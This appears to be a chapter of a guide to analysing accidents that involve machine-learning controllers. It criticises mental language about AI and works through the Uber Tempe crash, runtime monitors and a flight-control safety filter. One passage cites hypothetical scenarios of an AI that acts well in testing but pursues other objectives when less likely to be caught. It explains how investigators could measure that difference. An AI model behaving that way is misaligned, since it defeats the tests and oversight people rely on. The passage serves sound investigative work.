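The AI researcher Drew McDermott worried about how such words affect the people who use them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he criticizes the habit of giving programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He writes that a researcher who does this is begging the question until "proven innocent". He recommends calling the program "G0034" instead and trying to convince someone that G0034 does part of what the original name implied. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) summarizes a discussion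 by Melanie Mitchell, who lists the lure of such names among the fallacies in thinking about AI.

Accident analysts can use the same trick:

- Rename the lander's "Indicator State" to G0034. The code still shows that a leg sensor sets G0034 and that the engine shutdown rule reads it, so a stranger could work out that it stands for touchdown.
- Rename Uber's class "bicycle" to "class 3". The NTSB's account still shows how class 3 affected the predicted path, and a test set would show how often class 3 goes with real bicycles. The original name is justified, but only for those purposes.
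- Rename "the network's understanding of pedestrians" to G0034. Nobody can point to the thing that has the new name until the analyst says which activations, outputs or weights it refers to.

The classes are also names that developers chose. Uber's software classed the pedestrian as "other" several times, which means only that it assigned her none of its remaining classes. Nobody would call that a belief about what she was. The software produced "bicycle" in the same way, though that label sounds more like a belief.

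A value inside a network has no label to rename, so it has to meet a stricter standard, namely the earlier tests for decoding, consistency and effect on the command. By analogy, Uber's recorded class passes on effect but does poorly on consistency, because it kept alternating while the pedestrian walked steadily across the road. The software held one definite class at each moment and had no value for "unclear", so it was never undecided, even though we would use that word for a person who alternated like this.

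A reasonable convention for reports is to use *held* for a value that a log or the code shows the software had, *represents* for a variable when the network passes the tests on activations, and *believed* for people.

### Why CAST's questions about people don't transfer

CAST does ask about beliefs when the controller is a person, and for good reason. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human-factors expert, of Comair flight 5191. In 2006 the crew taxied to runway 26 at Lexington instead of runway 22 and began their takeoff on a runway too short for the aircraft. The list of flaws in the crew's mental model includes these:

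- They believed they were on runway 22.
- They thought the taxi route was the same as on earlier flights.
- They believed that their airport chart showed the route accurately.
- They believed that "lights were out all over the place", so they expected no runway lights.

The last belief is the most revealing, because the dark runway should have warned the crew, but they had another belief that accounted for it. Nelson also lists the circumstances: it was dark, the two runways looked alike from where the aircraft stood, the crew were short of sleep, and nobody had told them that the route differed from the chart. The analyst is supposed to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to find out why the crew's actions made sense to them.

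A network can't have found its output sensible or otherwise. The course material lists five kinds of factors that affect people's behavior, and only one of them transfers to a network more or less intact:

| Factor in a person's decision | In the Comair case | For a network |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, and conflicts between them | Economic pressure at a bankrupt airline | A training objective, fixed before use; any conflict was the developers' to resolve |
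| Unwritten rules and norms | The company had no procedure for checking the compass against the runway | Regularities in the training data |
| Whether information existed and whether the person could notice it | The airport had faxed the notice to Comair, but the crew's flight papers lacked it | Whether the input contained the information; this carries over |
| Demands on attention | Fatigue and a 40-second conversation during taxi | Limits on image size and processing time, set by the design |
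| Organizational context | Bankruptcy and wage concessions | None of its own; this belongs to developers and operators |

The charitable assumption can also mislead an investigator who applies it to a network. The investigator might call "bicycle" an understandable mistake because she was pushing one. The bicycle may be why the software output that class, but this is a reason that would have made sense to a person. The investigator can test it by removing the bicycle from the sensor data and checking whether the class changes. The same software had earlier output "vehicle" and "other", which have no obvious explanation of this kind.

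The investigator cannot interview the network. Some driving networks write explanations of their actions, but Manalu et al. and Foutter et al. found that an explanation can match an action without having influenced it.

For a network, the investigator should ask which features of the input, weights and design produced the output, and which change would have altered it. They should still ask why decisions made sense, but should ask this of the people who chose the data, wrote the rules and approved the system.

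Even in analyses of people and organizations, a belief listed as a process-model flaw may only restate the unsafe control action. Nelson's analysis lists among Comair's unsafe control actions that the airline did not develop or train procedures for confirming the runway, and among its process-model flaws that Comair believed such procedures were unnecessary. Without separate evidence for that belief, such as a memo or an interview, it can't explain the omission. By contrast, the analysis quotes the crew's remark about the lights, apparently in their own words, so the remark is evidence independent of what they did.

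Descriptions of machines often contain the same circular reasoning. Someone sees that a car didn't brake, concludes that it thought the road was clear, and then gives that thought as the reason it didn't brake.

### A test for sentences

A sentence about a process-model flaw should state five things:

1. the signal, meaning the output, stored variable or set of activations;
2. its recorded or inferred value;
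3. the true value;
4. the time, or the interval over which the value held;
5. the evidence for both values.

If the analyst can't supply one of these parts, the sentence should make clear what is missing. Another investigator with the same log can then check each part. Nobody can check "the car thought", because it doesn't identify which component of the car to examine.

The third item takes the most care, because the analyst must decide which variable is at issue before writing down a true value. In Tempe, the label "bicycle" was partly true, since there was a bicycle. The true value is "pedestrian" if the variable is the class of the road user, and "yes" if the variable is whether anyone will be in the SUV's path when it arrives.

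The table applies the test to sentences like those in reports and news stories. The examples come from the real and invented accidents in earlier sections.

| Typical sentence | Rewrite | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The car thought the road was clear. | For the last 2.9 seconds, the tracker's log shows no person on the map in the car's path. The camera images show a pedestrian there. | Identifies the map. The detector had listed the pedestrian in three images, so "the car" had no single value. |
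| The software believed she was a bicycle. | The vehicle's data show that the software changed her class to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. She was on foot, pushing a bicycle, as the investigators established. | Records a change of class, which made the software discard her earlier positions. |
| The software didn't realize that she was crossing. | From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the predicted path in the vehicle's data did not cross into the SUV's lane. The road's dimensions and the damage to the SUV show that she was walking toward it. | Puts the error in the predicted path, and in an interval that began early enough to brake. |
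| The car decided not to brake. | At 1.2 seconds before impact, the predicted path correctly put her in front of the SUV. A rule that Uber had introduced then suppressed braking for one second. | Shows that this value was right, and directs the reader to the rule and its authors. |
| The network was 90 percent sure. | In the last image before the crash, the classifier returned "bicycle" with a score of 0.9. The object was a pedestrian. In night tests, outputs with this score were right half the time. | Separates the score from the frequency of correct answers. |
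| The drone underestimated the wind. | In a 9 m/s wind, 55 percent of the simulated runs succeeded, against all of them in calm air. The drone had no wind sensor, and the researchers reported no test for a wind value in its activations. | Makes no claim about an estimate, so the other explanations stay open. |
| The cars misunderstood the tow truck. | According to Waymo, its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a pickup that was being towed at an angle on December 11, 2023. Waymo did not publish the predicted path. | Puts the error in an assumption about motion and marks the missing value. |
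| The network saw the person and ignored them. | In the last three seconds, a probe read "person in path: yes", which was true. Changing the value to "no" made the car speed up, and random changes rarely did. The car never braked. | Keeps the internal finding. "Ignored" was wrong, because the command depended on the value. |

The rewrites are longer, which is a drawback in a summary. A summary can use a short form such as "the map showed nobody in the path", as long as the full sentence appears in the findings.

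Mental words are hardest to avoid when describing AI agents that keep written notes. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, an AI realizes that obeying a command would put the system in a hazardous state and chooses not to comply. An investigator could establish from a log that the agent received such a command at a certain time and did not carry it out. The log may also contain a note, written beforehand, that the command was dangerous. If the agent complies in several reruns with that note deleted, but still does not comply when other notes of similar length are deleted instead, the investigator can report that its noncompliance depended on the note. Adding that the agent "realized" the danger or "chose" not to comply would give the investigator nothing more to check.

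In another of their scenarios, an AI behaves well in testing and pursues other objectives when it is less likely to be caught. McCarthy's case for mental language is stronger here, because "it conceals its objectives" predicts that the AI will behave differently in otherwise identical situations depending on signs of a test. But an investigator can measure that difference directly, so the report should give the rates of the harmful action with and without those signs before discussing whether "conceals" is a fair description.

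### The opposite error

Reporting only inputs and outputs, which some investigators will consider safest, would have been a mistake for the Mars Polar Lander. The description "sensor pulse in, engine shutdown out" leaves out the variable Indicator State and the missing line of code that should have reset it.

A rule against describing internal states is a bad one for networks too when experiments support the description. For example, Bush and colleagues' Sokoban experiments support the claim that the agent's moves depend on activations that represent its planned route. An investigator who deletes that claim as too psychological omits an experimental result. Mini and colleagues' maze network is an even clearer case, because it represented the cheese's position and often went to the corner anyway. A report stating only that the agent missed the cheese would lead engineers to improve its recognition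 of cheese, which may have been working.

Terms that sound more cautious than "believed", such as "represents", "encodes" and "state estimate", need the same scrutiny because they also make claims about the network. "Process model" may be the most tempting of these terms, since STAMP provides a box for it and an empty box looks like unfinished work. McDermott's renaming test applies to all of them. If an analyst can't say which numbers make up the state estimate and what changes when somebody alters them, the right entry is "none identified".

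### Who appears to be at fault

The subject of a sentence also affects who seems responsible. The MIT course material calls blame the enemy of safety, on the grounds that it belongs in the courts and hinders understanding of what happened. *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (Stringfellow, 2010) finds that many safety engineers want blame-free reports but struggle with methods that seem to make individuals look culpable.

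"The car decided not to brake" has a different defect. It leaves out every person, including those who could have changed the rule that suppressed braking, and nobody can retrain, interview or regulate "the car" as a decision-maker. Researchers could test how strongly such wording affects readers by giving two groups the same facts about Tempe. One group would read "the car decided not to brake" and the other "a rule that Uber had introduced suppressed braking", and both would be asked to divide responsibility among the operator, the company and the software.

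The second wording could seem to blame Uber's engineers. A CAST analyst addresses this by asking why the rule made sense to them, starting with their concern about false alarms.

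## From the flaw to its causes and to safety constraints

An investigator may correctly report that the invented car's map showed nobody in its path while a pedestrian was crossing at dusk, but engineers also need to know why the map was wrong to prevent the next accident. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), sorts causes into three levels: the events, the conditions that directly produced them, and the inadequate controls that let those conditions arise. A process-model flaw belongs to the middle level. Leveson expects the most benefit from correcting the inadequate controls, because the same ones contribute to many different losses.

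### Six questions, in order

The five classification questions establish what kind of flaw occurred, and six more establish how it came about. The answers in the table are for the invented dusk accident, with some details added.

| Question | Where to look | Answer for the dusk accident |
|---|---|---|
| Was the variable in the specification? | Requirements, list of classes, labeling instructions | Partly. "Person" was a class, but no requirement limited how often the detector could miss people at dusk. |
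| Was feedback on it available? | Recorded inputs, other sensors | Yes. People who viewed the images could find the pedestrian. |
| Was the value kept over time? | Update rules, memory, network design | No. The tracker discarded three separate sightings. |
| Was the condition inside the operating domain? | Specification, settings in force that day | Yes. The specification included dusk. |
| Who assumed it was covered? | Release records, interviews | The release team, which relied on an average over all light levels. |
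| What would have told them otherwise? | Test reports, logs from other cars | A miss rate for each light level, which nobody calculated. |

The order matters because an early answer can explain a later one. For example, the controller may have had no feedback on a variable because nobody specified it. The order also delays the question about people until the investigator knows what they would have needed to notice. An investigator who starts by asking "who assumed?" will probably find someone to blame before finding out what went wrong.

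The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, illustrates the last two questions. Operators were restarting a reactor with new catalyst and warming it with ethylbenzene, and the two substances reacted until the reactor burst. The operators and the designers believed no such reaction was possible. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, without an explosion. Leveson suggests that Shell could have used any change in the catalyst as a leading indicator, a sign of rising risk that people can check before an accident.

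A network's weights can stay the same while a supplier changes the camera or an operator moves the cars to another city. The investigator should find the tests on which people based their assumption, note when those tests took place, and list what changed afterward.

According to the analysis of Comair flight 5191 in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, the airport authority believed that airport users would report any confusion, but it had set up no channel for such reports. Developers of a detector can make the same mistake if they treat an absence of reported misses as a sign that the detector is working well. A detector can't log a pedestrian it missed, so evidence of misses has to come from another sensor, from drivers who take over, or from people who review the images.

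### Matching constraints to flaws

A safety constraint should state which controller must do what, and under which conditions. Each kind of flaw calls for a different constraint, and each constraint can introduce a new hazard.

| Flaw | Constraint | Example | Hazard it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the variable | New feedback | Give the drone's policy a wind reading | The policy relies on a sensor that breaks |
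| Value lost between moments | Retained state | Have the tracker count sightings that aren't consecutive | The value outlives the facts |
| Unfamiliar input handled like any other | A monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Alert the planner when the images differ from the training data | False alarms |
| Operating domain wider than the evidence | A narrower operating domain | Don't let the car drive itself after sunset | A sudden handover to the driver |
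| Uncertain value treated as certain | A more cautious action | Slow down at the first sighting | Needless braking in traffic |

Engineers who retain a value also need a rule for discarding it, which the Mars Polar Lander's software lacked.

The tracker illustrates how far retained state can help. The invented car had to start braking about one second before it reached the pedestrian, so the tracker had roughly 19 images in which to put the pedestrian on the map. Assume independent errors and the detection rates from the belief-update example, 10 percent with a pedestrian present and 1 percent without. Compare the rule requiring two sightings in a row with a rule requiring any three sightings in the last 30 images:

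| Rule | Pedestrian on the map in time | False pedestrians per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two in a row | 15% | About 4 |
| Any three in 30 | 29% | About 12 |

The new rule nearly doubles the chance of braking in time but also triples the number of false pedestrians. It still fails in seven cases out of ten, so the tracker can't make up for a detector this poor. The investigator should recommend changing the rule only together with another measure, such as keeping the car off the road at dusk until the detector improves.

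The car can enforce that limit without using the detector. It can determine when dusk begins from a clock, its satellite position and a table of sunset times, none of which relies on image recognition.

A more cautious action lets a car respond before it is sure. If *p* is the probability that a person is in the path, *F* the cost of braking for nobody and *M* the cost of failing to brake for somebody, braking has the lower expected cost when

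*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed pedestrian is 19 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at any probability above 5 percent. In the earlier belief-update example, the first sighting already raised the probability to 9 percent. People have to choose the ratio of 19, and it belongs in the specification, where others can question it. Probabilities like the 9 percent must also be calibrated, or the formula will give a false impression of precision.

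The car can also slow down instead of stopping. From 30 km/h, its braking distance is about 5 meters instead of 14. The National Academies suggest other responses to uncertainty, such as turning up the headlights at night and keeping well clear of any unfamiliar object that looks able to move.

### Monitors and their error rates

"Add a monitor" is an incomplete recommendation because monitors check different things. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types, with an aircraft's runway detector as their example:

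- An operating-domain monitor checks whether conditions such as weather or position are within the specification.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input differs from the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs in the network's activations or outputs that the network is making an error.

In the dusk accident, an operating-domain monitor would not have raised an alarm, because the specification included dusk. An out-of-distribution monitor might have, but Dario and colleagues note that unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error, since a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. A monitor of the network's outputs is the best candidate. Dario and colleagues cite one that looks for labels that flip and objects that disappear, and the invented pedestrian appeared and disappeared three times. In Tempe, the class alternated between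 vehicle and "other" until 2.7 seconds before impact, so such a monitor could have raised an alarm before the earliest braking deadline, 2.1 seconds before impact. The alarm would have helped only if the software had a safe response to it.

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs also have a weakness that more careful engineering may not remove. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network's activations may look ordinary, and the monitor will then miss the object. Engineers can test a monitor on unusual objects kept out of the training data, but they can't know before release whether the unfamiliar objects it later encounters will resemble those.

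Tests can also overstate how well a monitor works. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an alarm for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The alarm compares how likely a change of state is with how likely the reverse change would be. The researchers compared normal and shifted data from matching times, using ten copies of the policy in each environment, and found no additional advantage in detection. A variant called ACTI-Forward raised alarms sooner and had a better balance of precision and recall, but the false-alarm rates did not differ significantly. The researchers report that, based on their pilot alone, the gain from including the policy's actions would have looked about ten times as large as it did in the main test.

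An investigator who recommends a monitor should ask for its detection rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the vehicle will use, measured in conditions like those of the accident. A false-alarm rate that sounds low may be too high in practice. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of images raises 360 false alarms an hour. To raise only one an hour, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one image in 36,000.

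Too many false alarms can also cause the next accident. They can train operators to ignore alerts, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns, or lead engineers to suppress the system's response, as happened at Uber.

### When "retrain on more data" is another "pilot error"

The MIT OpenCourseWare slides summarize the traditional response to operator error as "suspend, retrain, admonish". They instead describe error as a symptom of the system in which people work, and warn that an organization that treats only symptoms will keep having the same accident. Retraining the network on more data can be the same response applied to a machine. It assumes that the controller closest to the accident was the cause and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. In the dusk accident, the tracker would still discard isolated sightings,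 and the release team would still rely on an average. In Tempe, better training might have kept the classification stable, but the rule that suppressed braking would have remained.

The recommendation is also easy to accept, because nobody outside the training team has to change anything. It is hard to prove wrong, because more data nearly always improves some measure.

Retraining a network does differ from retraining a pilot in one useful way: engineers can run the old and new versions on the same thousands of scenes and measure the difference. It is a sound recommendation if the following conditions hold:

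- Tests show that errors cluster in a condition the investigator can name.
- The inputs contain enough information for a correct answer.
- More examples of that condition are still reducing the errors.
- The recommendation specifies the kind of data and a target error rate.
- Somebody has explained why the data were missing and changed how the developers collect them.
- The developers repeat their tests in other conditions.

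The third condition calls for a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. The National Academies recommend using it to estimate how much data a target requires. Suppose the invented detector misses 50 percent of people in dark coats at dusk after training on 1,000 such examples, 35 percent after 2,000 and 25 percent after 4,000. The miss rate is falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so cutting it from 25 to 5 percent would take 25 times as many examples, or about 100,000. If the rate had stayed at 25 percent from 2,000 examples onward, more data of the same kind would probably do little, and the investigator should look at the camera, the labels or the network's design instead.

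Retraining a network can also make its safeguards out of date. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that an alarm about unfamiliar data can prompt developers to retrain both the network and the detector of unfamiliar inputs, and to revise the safety case, including the operating domain. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. DeepSTPA's control loops for development offer one way to trace an error back to training, but the investigator still has to establish which training decision to change.

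### A network flying under a safety filter

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and restrict what its commands can do. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test of such a design. A network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft that has a human pilot. A second program, the run-time assurance filter, checks every command and must keep the two aircraft a safe distance apart and the wingman inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor enforces limits such as angle of attack, and a safety pilot aboard the wingman can take over at any time.

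The filter changes the network's command as little as it can. If *x* is the state of the two aircraft and *u*ₙ the network's command, the filter sends on the command

*u*\* = the *u* that minimizes ‖*u*ₙ − *u*‖², subject to *B*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every constraint *i*

The first part measures how far a command is from the one the network issued. If the network's command satisfies all the constraints, the distance is zero and the command passes unchanged.

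Each barrier constraint *B* starts from a safety margin *h*(*x*), which is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. Leaving out the index *i*, the constraint is

*B*(*x*, *u*) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*u* + α(*h*(*x*))

Here *a* + *bu* is the rate at which the margin changes under command *u*, and α(*h*) is an allowance that grows with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The constraint therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large and not at all when it is zero.

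Suppose that the aircraft must stay 150 meters apart, that the command is simply the wingman's closing speed, and that the allowance is one-tenth of the margin per second. The margin is the distance minus 150, and the constraint reduces to *u* ≤ 0.1*h*. The network keeps commanding 20 m/s:

| Distance | Margin | Highest speed allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 m | 300 m | 30 m/s | 20 m/s |
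| 250 m | 100 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 150 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

Real aircraft can't change speed instantly. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a wingman may be at a permitted distance but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The margin must therefore exclude every state from which no command could keep the aircraft safe.

The filter is a controller with a process model that an investigator can read, whereas nothing in the network is labeled as a state estimate, a process model or a control algorithm. In the filter, the positions and speeds in *x* are the state estimate, *a* and *b* describe how the process responds, *h* contains the required relationship between the aircraft, and the minimization is the control algorithm. After a collision, the investigator could compare the distance in the filter's log with the true distance, and the filter's equations with the aircraft's actual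 motion.

The filter and the network get their position reports from the same source, although Hobbs and colleagues describe the filter as completely independent of the network's control structure. In the example, if the reported distance is 450 meters and the true distance is 250, the filter allows 20 m/s, twice what it should. The network may have issued the wrong command for the same reason. Hobbs and colleagues include a scenario in which the airframe provides a wrong estimate of the state, and the network and filter act on it. Their remedy is the safety pilot, who can check the instruments against the view from the window. They also require the filter to check its inputs against earlier values and the aircraft's limits. That should catch a sudden jump of 200 meters, but it could miss an error that grows slowly.

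Their tables list 16 scenarios for the commands the filter sends. Several are recognizable process-model flaws, such as a faulty position report, a wrong setting for the safe distance, or an angle of attack outside the range for which engineers designed the filter. For the network's commands there are only four:

| Unsafe control action by the network | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Commands something unsafe | Training did not take the safety constraints into account |
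| Gives no command | A fault in the network component |
| Does not provide data for the recorder | A design flaw, or too little time to send the data |
| Commands too early or too late | The network is out of step with the airframe and the filter |

None of the four concerns the network's state estimate, its learned assumptions or unfamiliar inputs. The explanation for an unsafe command goes straight to training and leaves out what the network responded to in flight. A fuller table might add that the network's activations stop tracking the lead's turn, or that its weights rely on maneuvers that occurred only in simulation.

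Hobbs and colleagues call their tables work in progress, and this gap matters less for collisions if the filter blocks every command that would lead to one. But the filter has no information about jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, which can make the wingman lose control. Hobbs and colleagues leave that hazard to the safety pilot and to penalties in the network's training, so an investigator of a jet-wash accident would find no scenario in the tables for what the network got wrong.

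The design would at least preserve the evidence, because the recorder stores the inputs and outputs of both the network and the filter. With the network's weights, the investigator could rerun it and examine its activations. The record would also show how often the filter changed a command. A rising rate would be a leading indicator that the network was meeting conditions it handled badly, even on flights that ended safely. Hobbs and colleagues ask designers to set acceptable rates for the filter's missed detections and false alarms but don't propose figures.

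### A checklist for a finished analysis

A report on the dusk accident might conclude: "The vehicle's AI failed to recognize a pedestrian because of distribution shift. The developer should retrain the network on more diverse data." This conclusion sounds technical and may be partly true. The table applies a checklist to it.

| Check | The weak finding |
|---|---|
| Does it name the signal, its value, the true value, the time and the evidence? | No. "The AI" could be the detector, the tracker or the planner, and the detector listed the pedestrian three times. |
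| Would correcting the value have changed the action in time? | Not addressed |
| Do all six causal questions have an answer, or an "unknown" that names the missing record? | No. "Distribution shift" replaces the answers, without any figures on how common dusk was in training and in use. |
| Is there separate evidence for every assumption it attributes to people? | It mentions no people's assumptions, so nobody learns why the release team approved driving at dusk. |
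| Does each recommendation give a named controller a duty, with a test it could fail? | No. Any added data would count as "more diverse". |
| Would the recommendations have prevented this accident? | Unknown, since nobody reran the images on a retrained network with the same tracker |
| Does it state what hazards the recommendations could introduce? | No |
| Does any safeguard depend on the same input as the controller it protects? | Not asked. The tracker depended entirely on the detector. |

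Another quick check is whether the finding would also fit a different accident. This finding would fit almost any accident involving a camera.

A stronger version would read: "For the last 2.9 seconds, the tracker's log showed no person in the car's path, although the images show a pedestrian there. The detector found her in three images, but the tracker discarded all three detections because they were not consecutive. The release team approved driving at dusk based on an average miss rate. The company shall not operate the car between sunset and sunrise until the detector meets a separate miss-rate limit for people in dark clothing in low light. The planner shall reduce speed after any single detection of a person in the car's path, and the company shall measure how often the car slows this way when nobody is there."
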